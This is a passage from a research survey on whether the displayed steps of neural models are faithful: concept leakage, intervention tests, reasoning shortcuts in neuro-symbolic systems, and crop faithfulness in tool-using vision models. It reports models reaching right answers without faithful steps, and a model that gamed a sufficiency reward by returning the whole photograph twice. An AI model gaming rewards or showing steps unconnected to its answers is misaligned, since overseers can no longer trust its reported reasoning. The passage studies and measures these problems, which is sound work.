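In another of their experiments, the answer was yes if at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the model had labels for only two of them. Those two settle the answer when they agree, which is half the time. When they disagree, the third decides, so knowing only the first two allows at most 75% accuracy. The model was right more than 90% of the time because its two concept values had come to carry information about the third.

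Rounding removes much of this information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports high accuracy from unrounded values on two datasets whose concepts are unrelated to the answer. With rounded values, accuracy fell to about 50%, as expected for unrelated concepts.

But rounding doesn't remove all hidden information. Mahinpei and colleagues also tried meaningless concepts, each of which split the digit images into two groups at random. With one such concept, a network predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 56% accuracy from rounded values and 59% from unrounded ones. With 100 concepts, it reached 78% and 92%. Many yes-or-no values together can describe an image quite well, even if none of them means anything. A module that returns 36 rounded probabilities could in principle pass on hidden information the same way, through its choice of boxes.

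Designers can also build the rounding into the model. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes "hard" versions, which predict the answer from concepts already converted to 0 or 1. This can lower accuracy. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports tests in which hard models started out much less accurate than models that used a softer penalty on extra information, and gained less from the first few corrections.

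### What happened when researchers replaced concepts

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tested interventions on models that graded arthritis in knee x-rays and identified bird species. The x-ray model first predicted ten features, such as bone spurs and joint narrowing, then used them to predict a grade from 0 to 3. The researchers replaced predicted features with the values radiologists had recorded and ran the rest of the model again. Replacing two features reduced the typical error (root mean square) from over 0.4 to about 0.3 of a grade.

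Unlike with the dependence score, the researchers compared the new grades with the correct ones rather than with the grades that the replacements implied. The step from features to grade is learned, so no fixed rule gives the implied grade. The improvement shows that the grades depended on the features and generally moved in the right direction, but not how often an individual grade changed as it should.

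One of Koh and colleagues' models got slightly worse when its predicted features were replaced with the correct ones. Its training had put very little weight on predicting the features accurately, and its feature values matched the real ones less well. It was harder to explain why replacing features helped less when the model ended in a single linear layer than when it ended in a small neural network, since the two versions had predicted the features and grades about equally well beforehand. Koh and colleagues concluded that accuracy on the features and the task isn't enough to predict how a model will respond to an intervention.

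Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, show how large the difference can be. They chose pairs of models with nearly identical accuracy, replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones, and measured how far accuracy fell short of that of the same kind of final layer trained on true concepts.

| Dataset | Concept accuracy of the two models | Task accuracy of the two models | Shortfall after replacement |
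|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | 99.3%, 99.5% | 99.0%, 99.1% | 0, 30.1 points |
| dSprites | 99.3%, 99.2% | 96.5%, 96.5% | 0, 13.9 points |
| 3dshapes | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 0, 67.4 points |

In the last row, both models used probabilities, and both predicted essentially every concept correctly once the probabilities were rounded. Replacing their predictions with the true values therefore did little more than round them. This had no effect on one model, but the other fell short by 67 points. An evaluation based only on step correctness would have rated the two models equally good.

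Parisini and colleagues argue that a bad result of this kind reliably indicates leakage, but that a good result doesn't rule it out. One objection is that a bad result could also occur because the replacement values are unlike anything the model saw in training. If "present" always came out as about 0.7 during training, the final layer may respond strangely to a 1 even if it uses no hidden information.

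Koh and colleagues had this problem with their bird classifier, whose final layer received raw scores with no natural value for "present". They used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". A version that received probabilities responded better to replacements, but its error rate without them was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the original. They also found that models whose final part was trained on true concepts did better than the others when every concept was replaced, but slightly worse when none was.

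When an intervention fails, the cause may be an unfamiliar value rather than an unfaithful step. Unfamiliar values are unlikely to explain a success, because a model thrown off by strange inputs has no particular reason to give the implied answer repeatedly. Control interventions help interpret the failures, because a model that also changes its answer when it shouldn't is probably reacting to the unfamiliar values. Even if those values explain the whole 67-point shortfall, a person who reads "present" in the display and types in a 1 will still get a bad result from that model.

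### Extra routes that leave the steps in control

The displayed steps may still influence the answer even when the model has another route to it. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary, because a list of concepts rarely contains everything the task requires. Espinosa Zarlenga trained bird classifiers on only 22 concepts. One with no extra route identified 47.6% of birds correctly, while one with 500 additional unlabelled values, which could carry any information from the picture, identified 73.3%.

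The second model also improved more when it received correct concepts, because its training strongly penalized wrong answers after all its concepts had been replaced with the true ones. Without that penalty, models with the same extra route hardly responded to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in different models. On average, the model with the extra route shared 4.3 of its five with the model without it, about as many as two training runs of the model without the route shared with each other (4.5). When the model with the extra route was trained without the penalty, the overlap was 2.0.

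A module network might benefit from similar training. Giving the count module the visual features may do less harm if training also replaces the find module's output with correct boxes and then penalizes wrong answers. The teacher-guided network for GQA sometimes received correct outputs during training, but its developers didn't test whether its answers followed when a step's output was changed.

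Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, found a gap in this defence, because the penalty applies only when all the concepts are correct and people usually correct only a few. The researchers proved that correcting a concept while the hidden information stays fixed can make the answer worse by any amount, even in a model arbitrarily close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for harmless leakage. They reduced the problem by adding a penalty for any correction along the way that increases the error.

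Correcting a step can make a correct answer wrong. Suppose the find module regularly misses one dog, and the count module has learned to add one to compensate. When there are three dogs, find returns two and the model correctly answers three. If someone corrects find's output to include all three, the model answers four. The answer does depend on find's output, but not in the way the program implies, so the intervention counts as a failure. A test that checked only whether the answer changed would miss this failure.

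### Swapping values between runs

Researchers can avoid unfamiliar values by taking the replacement from another run of the same model. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed this idea for neural networks in general, starting with *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). They compare a network with a simpler algorithm that it might be carrying out. If the two match, they should give the same answers in ordinary use and respond the same way to any intervention.

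In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on one input, saves an internal value, and inserts it into a run on a different input. Making the same swap in the algorithm gives the answer the network should produce if it follows the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes this accuracy as a graded measure of faithfulness. It is the dependence score with replacements taken from the model's own runs.

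In a module network, an investigator can move find's output between sentences about the same photograph, but usually not between photographs, because the seventh box in one has nothing to do with the seventh box in another. Suppose a photograph shows three dogs and two cats, and the sentence is "There are three dogs". The investigator runs find[cats] on the photograph, substitutes its output for that of find[dogs], and lets count continue. The program now implies a count of two and an answer of False. If Layer-count still outputs three, it is recognizing the dogs by itself. The inserted probabilities are real outputs of find, although pairing them with a sentence about dogs is still unusual.

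### When almost any network fits almost any algorithm

Most neural networks have no part labelled "find". To run the same test on them, researchers must first decide which internal numbers stand for which step. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), also from Geiger's group, makes clear that whether a network implements an algorithm always depends on this choice. Researchers often train a mapping that converts a layer's activity into new variables, make the swap in those variables, and convert the result back.

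Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed that allowing arbitrarily complicated mappings can make the test meaningless. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, such mappings can perfectly match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. The two main assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and that each layer can be set to produce any desired output. A sufficiently powerful mapping can then identify the input, work out the algorithm's answer itself, and write in activity that produces that answer, so a perfect match doesn't show that the network uses the algorithm.

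Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments that went further than their theorem. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. With complicated mappings, untrained language models matched the proposed algorithm on 100% of swaps, even though they couldn't do the task and so can't have been using the algorithm to do it. They no longer matched it when the test sentences used names that the mapping hadn't seen, so testing on new data is a useful safeguard. Sutter and colleagues caution that there is no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping should be.

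The objection is much weaker for a module network, because the design fixes which output corresponds to which step. The output of find[dogs] has one number for each box, and the program determines which module receives it next. The investigator edits those numbers directly, without training a mapping. The closest equivalent in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, which used individual neurons without transforming them, generally scored lowest of the methods they compared. A high score on a module network would therefore be harder to get by accident. The investigator still has to choose a threshold for counting a box as "selected", but that leaves little room for a false match.

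This protection depends on modules passing outputs that people can read. The modules in Vector-NMN, the network that generalized well to new questions about coloured shapes, pass each other plain vectors. An investigator would first have to learn a mapping to make a vector stand for "only the black dogs", and the objection would then apply in full.

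## Why correct answers do not determine the steps

An intervention can show that an answer depends on a step, but not that the step is correct. Training a network to give correct answers doesn't guarantee correct steps either. A network might correctly answer thousands of questions about how many dogs are in an image even if its find module doesn't find dogs. Research on neuro-symbolic models explains why. In these models, a neural network reads concepts from the input and a logical rule turns the concepts into an answer. Often many different readings give every right answer, and training on answers alone can't distinguish between them.

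In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) study these unintended readings, which they call reasoning shortcuts. In their main example, a self-driving car's network reports whether a camera image shows a red light and whether it shows pedestrians. A fixed rule makes the car stop if the network reports either one. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights still stops the car whenever it should, so training never corrects it. If someone reuses that network in an ambulance, with a new rule that allows it to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are people in the road.

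### Counting the solutions

The true concepts are what is actually in the scene, and the learned concepts are what the network outputs. Marconato and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut as a set of learned concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts. More training can't remove a shortcut, because the network has already reached the best possible training score.

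Their theorem counts the solutions by treating the network as a mapping, α, from each combination of true concepts, g, to the combination that the network reports:

number of solutions = number of mappings α for which rule(α(g)) = rule(g) for every g in the training data

The intended mapping, which reports every g as it is, is always one of these solutions, and all the others are shortcuts. The theorem assumes that the true concepts can be recovered from the input and that each combination of them has exactly one answer. Its count includes only networks that give definite reports. If two such solutions exist, so do infinitely many mixtures of them, such as one that gives each a probability of one half.

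The car has two yes/no concepts, so there are four kinds of scene and 4⁴ = 256 possible mappings. A clear road is the only scene where the car should go, so the network has to report it correctly. The network can report each of the other three scenes as any of the three, because all of them mean "stop". That leaves 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings, of which 26 are shortcuts. Here are two of them:

| True scene | Intended report | Swapped | All red lights | Answer |
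|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | Clear road | Clear road | Clear road | Go |
| Red light only | Red light only | Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | Pedestrian only | Red light only | Red light only | Stop |
| Both | Both | Both | Red light only | Stop |

*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) gives a quicker formula for the number of solutions when the training data covers every combination and the network can learn any mapping. An answer that follows from n combinations contributes a factor of nⁿ. For the car, this gives 1¹ × 3³ = 27 solutions. If the answer is whether an odd number of three bits are 1, each of the two answers follows from four combinations, so there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 solutions.

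Extra requirements reduce the count:

| What training requires | Solutions for the car |
|---|---|
| Right answers to "is at least one present?" | 27 |
| The same, and different reports for different scenes | 6 |
| Right answers to "is at least one present?" and "are both present?" | 4 |
| Both questions, and labels for the two scenes where the concepts differ | 1 |
| "Is at least one present?", with each concept read from its own part of the image | 1 |

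If training includes both questions, the network has to report the clear road and the scene with both hazards correctly. It can still report each of the other two scenes as either "red light only" or "pedestrian only", which gives 2 × 2 = 4 possible mappings. Labelling those two scenes leaves only the correct mapping. If training includes only the first question, the same labels leave three mappings, because the network could still misreport the scene with both hazards.

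The last row needs no labels. Suppose one reader sees only the traffic light and another sees only the road. When the light isn't red and the road is clear, both must report "no". When the light is red and the road is clear, the second reader still reports "no", so the first must report "yes" for the car to stop. By the same reasoning, the second reader must report "yes" when the road is blocked.

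Whether this remedy works depends on the rule. If the question were whether exactly one hazard is present, both readers could reverse their reports and every answer would still be right.

### From concepts to modules

In a module network, find corresponds to the concept reader, and modules such as count and equal correspond to the rule. The correspondence is closest in the Sum-count version of the photograph network, where count adds up find's probabilities. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs and the detector proposes 36 boxes. Selecting any two boxes gives the right count, and there are 630 possible pairs. Training on many photographs rules out most wrong selections, but not those that always contain as many boxes as there are dogs. For example, if find[dogs] selected each dog's head, the count would be right whenever the heads were visible.

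The same reasoning applies to the football passage with touchdowns of 2, 3 and 75 yards. Assume that find[touchdown] selects some of the three and makes the same selection whichever question comes next:

| Questions the network must answer correctly | Selections that work |
|---|---|
| Longest | 4 (any that include 75) |
| Longest and shortest | 2 (those that include 2 and 75) |
| Longest, shortest and how many | 1 (all three) |

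This fits the results of training on paired questions, which improved the steps most when the pairs covered all three types.

The theorem applies only loosely to module networks because it assumes a fixed rule, while filter, relocate and some versions of count are learned. A learned rule usually adds solutions, since a later module can compensate for an earlier one's errors, as in a collapse.

It also assumes that correct concepts give the best possible training score. The soft maximum in find-max-num breaks this assumption because the score is higher when find selects only the longest touchdown. Training can therefore favour this shortcut over the intended solution.

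The number of possible outputs is also a difficulty. There are 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, ways to select from 36 boxes in one photograph, and a given box, such as the seventh, marks a different thing in each photograph. Nobody could list all the mappings the way one can for the car.

Finally, the theorem describes networks that fit their training answers perfectly. The photograph networks answered only about 70% of test questions correctly, so some of their wrong steps are probably ordinary mistakes. A find module that can't recognize safety pins may just need more examples of them, whereas more examples of the same kind won't remove a shortcut.

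### How often trained networks take shortcuts

The theorem gives the number of solutions but not which one training will reach. If networks nearly always settled on the intended one, the other 26 wouldn't matter much. Marconato and colleagues tested this with three kinds of neuro-symbolic model:

- DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to an answer.
- Semantic Loss penalizes a network when its concepts and its answer break the rule.
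- Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth.

One task was the three-bit problem above, and another was to add two handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The training data included every combination. For each task and kind of model, the researchers collected a group of 30 trained models that fitted the answers almost perfectly. In four of the six groups, every model had taken a shortcut, and in the other two, at least 83% had. For example, a network that sees both digits at once can report a 3 and a 5 as a 5 and a 3 without changing the sum. When the researchers made the models read each bit or digit separately, none took a shortcut.

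Reading each digit separately was no longer enough when the training data had gaps. In the next task, the training set contained only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The researchers tried three remedies. One rewarded the network for reconstructing the image from its concepts, another encouraged it to use all the concepts about equally often, and the third supplied some concept labels. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

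| Model | Answers, no remedy | Digits, no remedy | Digits, best single remedy | Digits, all three remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 96.2 |
| Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 | 21.5 | 47.2 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 | 53.9 | 98.5 |

The Semantic Loss model got nearly every sum right but nearly every digit wrong. It also benefited least from the three remedies combined. The researchers attribute this to the extra neural layer that predicts its answers. That layer has much the same effect as a flexible count module.

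The researchers also trained DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions. Without concept labels, it scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. With labels, its concept score rose to 60.5 and its action score fell to 68.2. The labels didn't fix the concepts used to predict left turns, because many of the labels for those concepts were wrong.

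#### When only one solution is left

Removing every shortcut from a task doesn't ensure that training finds the intended solution. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, trained several systems on four sums: 0+0=0, 0+1=1, 2+3=5 and 2+4=6. A network must read 0 and 1 correctly to get all four right, but it can misread 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3 respectively, or as 4, 1 and 2.

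The researchers' system and another, NeurASP, each read an average of 41.1% of the test digits correctly over ten runs. Zeros and ones make up 41% of the MNIST test images of these five digits, so both systems apparently took a shortcut in almost every run.

Adding the sum 0+2=2 leaves only the intended reading. NeurASP's accuracy then rose to 97.4%, but the researchers' system reached only 68.3% and needed two more sums, both logically redundant, to reach 99.5%. DeepProbLog stayed at 0.2% and Logic Tensor Networks at 19.1%, whichever sums the researchers added. Any network that got all the sums right would read at least the zeros and ones correctly, so the wrong concepts in these two systems came from a failure to learn the task rather than from a shortcut.

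### Remedies and their limits

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the remedies and concludes that none works in every case. The most direct remedy is to label concepts. Labelling every combination of concepts would eliminate all shortcuts, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts. If some combinations have no labels, a flexible network can fit the labelled ones and misclassify the rest.

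A method that needs fewer labels is to give the network a few labelled examples of each concept and have it classify new inputs by their similarity to those examples. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) developed this approach in *Right for the Right Reasons*. In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), one labelled image per digit is enough to distinguish the intended reading from the others. The approach works when examples of a concept resemble each other and differ from everything else, which is true of handwritten digits but less true of a concept like "the road is clear". According to Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, neither this approach nor any other remedy tested on BDD-OIA prevented all shortcuts there.

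Training on several tasks that share concepts can also help if the tasks are chosen well. The overview's example has two training pairs, (4, 5) and (3, 2). A network trained on each pair's sum and whether its first digit is larger could still read 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 4, 3 and 6. The overview recommends the sum and the product instead. With these two pairs, a network could still read every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4, since neither the sum nor the product depends on the order, so the overview's statement that only the intended reading gets both right isn't quite correct. Adding the task of telling whether the first digit is larger would rule out this swap.

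In the 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues combined sums and products on a different set of pairs. All three kinds of model then scored above 98 on digits, compared with 0 when the models learned only sums.

Reading each part of the input separately is powerful when the input has clear parts. The overview describes a simple check by Wang and colleagues for a single reader that handles every part. The check gives the rule the same concept in every position and tests whether each concept produces a different answer. Addition passes because two sevens make 14 and no other repeated digit does. "Exactly one is true" fails because two yeses and two noes give the same answer.

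When a rule passes and the training data covers all combinations, reducing the answer error also reduces the concept error, but more slowly. With two parts, the limit on the concept error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the answer error, so a model with a 1% answer error could have a concept error of around 10%.

Module networks seem to have this kind of separation already, because they work on individual boxes, but leakage through LXMERT's vectors undermines it.

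Methods that need no labels or extra tasks are less reliable. Rewarding a network for reconstructing its input stops it from classifying two different digits as the same one, but not from swapping them. Encouraging the network to use all the concepts has the same weakness.

### Checking a task before training

Shortcuts come largely from the rule and the choice of training examples, so researchers can look for them before training a model. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) treat each training answer as a constraint on the mapping and check whether only the intended mapping satisfies all the constraints.

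One test for shortcuts is to swap two concept values, such as 1 and 2, and check whether the constraints still hold. If they do, there is a shortcut. Takemura and colleagues show that shortcuts can exist even when every such swap breaks a constraint. Their counterexample has three outputs, each of which must be one more than the output before it, with 0 following 2. The intended values are 0, 1, 2, but 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 also satisfy the constraints. Swapping any two values breaks a constraint, so the test misses both shortcuts.

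Their algorithm therefore searches all the mappings. It gives the constraints to a logic solver, confirms that the intended mapping satisfies them, excludes that mapping, and asks the solver for another. If there isn't one, the task has no shortcuts. The researchers proved that the algorithm is correct for one-to-one mappings, in which no two outputs share a concept. They also ran it without that restriction:

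| Task | Shortcuts, any mapping | Shortcuts, one-to-one only |
|---|---|---|
| Four sums of the digits 0 to 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Sums of 16 even or odd pairs | 35 | 1 |
| BDD-OIA driving | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

The first row is the task from Takemura and Inoue's experiment. The one-to-one search finds no shortcuts for this task, but the trained systems apparently used one. The search misses both possible shortcuts because one maps 2 and 4 to the same digit and the other maps 1 and 3 to the same digit. A search for collapse in a module network would also need to allow mappings that aren't one-to-one, because a collapsed find module can return the same single touchdown for passages that should give different sets.

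Each search took about half a second or less, but the solver stopped after 10,000 mappings. For the driving task, the researchers used only a few made-up examples, so the full training data might leave fewer shortcuts. They also proved that deciding whether a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no method can do it efficiently for every task unless P = NP.

When the algorithm finds shortcuts, a second procedure removes them by fixing one output at a time to its correct concept. Two fixed outputs were enough for the even and odd pairs, but the driving task required fixing all 21 of its outputs, which amounts to labelling everything.

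### What a measurement has to add

A shortcut gives the same answers to the training questions as the intended solution, so training accuracy can't distinguish the two. Accuracy on test questions of the same kind can't either. A network that answers 99% of questions correctly may get nearly all of its steps right or, like the Semantic Loss model, almost none.

The tests of agreement and dependence can miss a shortcut too. When the car's report lists a pedestrian as a red light, the report agrees with the decision to stop. If an investigator deletes the red light from the report, the car goes, as the rule implies. The network passes both tests because it uses its concepts to decide, even though one of them has the wrong name.

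Finding the error requires information beyond the original answers. Labelled steps are the most direct source, and a few may be enough if the investigator chooses them well. Takemura and colleagues give an example with four images of the digits 0 to 3. The first and fourth add up to 3, and so do the second and third. Eight ways of matching each image to a different digit fit these sums. Labelling the first image leaves two, and labelling the second as well leaves one.

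New tasks can also expose a shortcut, as the ambulance example does, if the intended and unintended readings give different answers. If a find module returns only the longest touchdown, asking for the shortest would expose the shortcut, as long as find still returns the same output for the new question.

Without labels, investigators can train several copies of a network and compare their steps. If a task has many shortcuts, the copies will probably learn different ones, and the differences show which concepts the correct answers do not determine. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues describe a method called bears, which trains small groups of networks, typically five to ten, and pushes them toward different solutions. Annotators can then label the concepts on which the networks differ most.

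Agreement between copies is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the copies may all have learned the same shortcut. That risk is high for the football network, because the soft maximum rewards every copy for returning only the longest touchdown. Comparing the copies with each other would not reveal this problem, but checking their outputs on a single passage with all its touchdowns labelled would.

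## The same question in current models that call tools or write out steps

Most of the networks discussed so far have a fixed set of named operations trained for the task. Since about 2023, large pretrained models have mostly replaced them. Some write a program that calls ready-made vision tools. Others crop parts of a picture while they answer, or write out their reasoning in words. They all display steps, so the same questions of correctness, agreement and dependence apply.

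### Two ways to use a program

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond NL2Code*, distinguish two designs. In the first, a model that reads both text and images writes a program, and the program's output is the answer:

program = model(image, question)

answer = run(program, image)

VisProg and ViperGPT, both from 2023, are well-known examples. Their programs call tools that already exist, such as an object detector.

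This design resembles the Sum-count network in that a fixed procedure computes the answer from the displayed outputs, so the two always agree. It also removes the usual cause of collapse. The detector isn't trained on the answers to these questions, so training doesn't push it to return only the black dogs when the program calls it to find dogs. But information can still leak in through the program. In the formula above, the model receives the image before it writes the program, so it could compute the answer first and then write a program that is sure to return it.

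In the second design, the program only prepares a picture, for example by enlarging part of it. The model looks at the result and then answers:

answer = model(run(program, image), question)

This is closer to Layer-count, because a flexible neural network produces the answer. The cropping models described below also keep the original photograph in their input, so they can answer correctly from the photograph even if the crop shows a blank wall.

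### Scoring steps without names or gold outputs

Step scores transfer most easily to the first design. In *Benchmarking Multimodal CoT Reward Model Stepwise by Visual Program*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran programs block by block and kept the intermediate results. They labelled each block according to whether it ran without errors, whether its logic passed automatic tests, and whether other models confirmed the vision tools' output. The labels matched human annotation 83% of the time. Like module-wise faithfulness, these labels measure correctness, but they depend partly on other models, which may make the same mistakes as the vision tools.

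A crop is harder to score than the output of a module like find[dogs], whose name specifies the correct output. A crop command contains only coordinates, so the investigator has to infer from the question what the region should show. Many different crops could serve equally well, and most question sets have no annotated boxes to compare them with. Researchers therefore usually ask another large model to judge each crop.

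### Right answers with the wrong crop

*CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested two models trained to crop pictures, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. It used V*, a set of 191 multiple-choice questions about details of small objects in large photographs, such as the colour of a pair of slippers on a boat.

The judge was GPT-4o. It received the question and one crop, and reported whether the crop clearly showed any object or content that the question mentions. If a model made several crops, one good crop was enough. The faithfulness rate is then:

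rate = right answers with at least one good crop ÷ all right answers

The rate was 57% for DeepEyes and 43% for Pixel-Reasoner. For roughly half of their correct answers, these models had not displayed the object they were asked about.

Hou and colleagues suggest that the models often guess from cues such as the answer options. The models may also see the object in the full photograph. Most of the V* questions don't require a crop. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model of the same size, answers 75.0% of them correctly without cropping, compared with 84.8% for DeepEyes and 79.6% for Pixel-Reasoner.

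The rate measures step correctness by a lenient standard. For a question about whether a mailbox is to the left or right of a woman, a crop showing only the woman would pass. Hou and colleagues print a run on this question as an example of unfaithful tool use, but the model's output describes the first crop as showing the woman's face. If that description is accurate, the run would count as faithful under the judge's instructions.

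The standard can also be too strict. A model might crop the wrong place, detect the mistake, and go back to the original photograph. Its answer would be well founded but would still count as unfaithful in the rate.

#### Rewarding good crops

Hou and colleagues blame the way such models are trained. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a right answer, and sometimes the mere use of a tool, without checking what the tool returned. Their own model, CodeV, has an additional reward:

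reward = a × (answer score) + b × (average score of the tool outputs)

Because b is smaller than a, the answer still matters most. During training, a different judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scores each output 1 if the image clearly contains at least one object from the question, 0.5 for a partial match and 0.25 for no match. The judge isn't given the model's reasoning or code, which Hou and colleagues had found unreliable and expensive to judge.

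CodeV matched DeepEyes's accuracy on V*, and its faithfulness rate was about 80%. That is a large improvement, but the training reward and the test use nearly the same criterion, so the result mainly shows that the training worked as intended. The improvement is also smaller on harder pictures. On HR-Bench 8K, a set of very high-resolution photographs, CodeV answered 71.3% of questions correctly, but only 13.3% of all questions had both a correct answer and a good crop.

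The rates also depend on how researchers run the models. Hou and colleagues found that another model, Thyme, used visual tools in fewer than 10% of its runs, which explains most of its 7% score on V*. But *FaithEyes* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of one tool call per question for Thyme on the same set. It also reports 3.1 calls per question for CodeV on HR-Bench 8K, whereas Hou and colleagues say CodeV almost never made more than two.

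### Comparing the crop with the answer

A judge can also check whether the crops support the answer. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, defined two scores for this, each 1 or 0 for a given question:

- Relevance = 1 if the judge says that the crops support everything the model's answer claims
- Sufficiency = 1 if the judge, given only the question and the crops, produces the correct answer

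Relevance is a form of step-answer agreement, because it compares the crops with whatever the model answered. Sufficiency measures correctness. If the slippers in question are blue, but the model crops a red pair and answers "red", the crop is relevant but not sufficient.

Liu and colleagues also trained a model of their own to produce sufficient crops. These are the averages on V*, in percent, with GPT-4o as the judge and a majority vote over five attempts:

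| Model | Relevance | Sufficiency | Relevance, human annotators | Sufficiency, human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 50.0 | 59.4 | 53.6 | 56.5 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 26.2 | 41.0 | 37.2 | 43.7 |
| Liu and colleagues' model | 61.3 | 75.9 | 69.6 | 71.7 |

DeepEyes's sufficiency was 85.4% on questions about a single object's attributes but 19.4% on questions about the relative positions of two objects. Its crops covered less than 1% of the picture on average, so they often fit only one of the two objects.

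The judge agreed with human annotators on about 90% of individual decisions, yet the averages could shift considerably. Pixel-Reasoner's relevance was 26.2% with the original instructions and 38.3% with reworded ones. The three models ranked in the same order under every judge and wording that Liu and colleagues tried on V*. The overlap scores for module networks behaved similarly.

The two scores also contradict each other in places. Liu and colleagues' model answered 174 of the 191 questions correctly, and the judge found its crops sufficient for 145, so at least 128 questions had both a correct answer and sufficient crops. Crops that are sufficient to establish the correct answer should also support that answer when the model gives it, so relevance should be at least 128 out of 191, but the judge's figure was 117. The judge probably guessed some of the answers when testing sufficiency.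 On the two-object questions, it rated 55.3% of this model's crops sufficient, while people rated 38.2% sufficient.

#### A loophole in sufficiency

A crop of the entire photograph leaves nothing out, so a reward for sufficiency alone encourages very large crops. Liu and colleagues therefore multiplied it by a second term that favours small ones:

size term = average amount of image data across attempts ÷ amount in this attempt

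This term counts the image data in tokens, the units in which the model receives a picture. Without it, the model learned to return the whole photograph twice. The laxer overlap rule for module networks has the same weakness.

On V*, a model trained only for correct, properly formatted answers had a sufficiency of 28.8%. Adding a reward that encouraged it to use the cropping tool, without checking the crops, lowered sufficiency to 7.9%.

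### A model that judges its own crops

FaithEyes, Wang and colleagues' model, uses the judge during both training and answering. After each crop, a second copy of the model receives the question and the crop, decides whether the crop is helpful, and gives a reason. The first copy receives this verdict before it continues. If the verdict is negative, the system discards the crop, and the first copy can try again or return to the original photograph.

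The verdicts also determine the tool reward:

tool reward = 1 − (failed calls + unhelpful calls) ÷ all calls

If a model makes three calls, and one crashes and another misses the object, its tool reward is 1/3. Unlike a flat bonus for using tools, this reward doesn't encourage extra calls.

Wang and colleagues calculated a faithfulness ratio much like the one in *CodeV*, but used a larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, as the outside judge. They counted only correct answers for which the model had produced at least one processed image. For the comparison below, they kept the crops the system would normally discard. Accuracy is the average over the three question sets, and all figures are percentages.

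| Version | Ratio, V* | Ratio, HR-Bench 4K | Ratio, HR-Bench 8K | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 86.7 | 76.2 | 53.1 | 79.4 |
| Model doesn't see the verdicts | 78.8 | 57.0 | 15.7 | 77.8 |
| Verdicts don't affect the reward | 75.5 | 40.8 | 9.8 | 78.1 |
| Neither | 72.2 | 33.5 | 4.6 | 76.1 |

A fair comparison includes the crops that the system discards. If the system discards a run's only crop as unhelpful, the run has no processed images left and drops out of the calculation. The ratio then rises even though the model hasn't produced any more good crops. For a larger version of FaithEyes on HR-Bench 8K, the ratio was 70.8% with all crops kept and 91.2% with the unhelpful ones discarded.

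The ratio measures whether the steps are correct, which in the table seems loosely connected to whether the answers are correct. From the bottom row to the top, the share of correct answers that have a helpful crop on HR-Bench 8K rises from 4.6% to 53.1%, while average accuracy rises by 3.3 points. The networks trained on sub-questions showed a similar pattern.

Wang and colleagues also measured the model's attention and found that the verdicts made it attend more to helpful crops and less to unhelpful ones. They caution that this isn't evidence that the answer depends strongly on the crops, which received far less attention than the text.

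### Replacing the crops

Hou and colleagues tested dependence directly by replacing every crop while the models answered V* questions. They tried a masked image, random noise, an unrelated part of the photograph, and no image. The ranges cover these four replacements.

| Model | Right answers with a good crop | Later reasoning changed | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 57% | 3–6% | 5–6% |
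| Pixel-Reasoner | 43% | 17–40% | 1–4% |
| CodeV | about 80% | 79–90% | 8–10% |

Hou and colleagues conclude that CodeV relies on its crops. The evidence is good for the text CodeV writes after a crop, but weaker for its answers, at least 90% of which stayed the same when the crop was useless. They report that in those cases CodeV often switched to another approach, such as reasoning from text or answering immediately.

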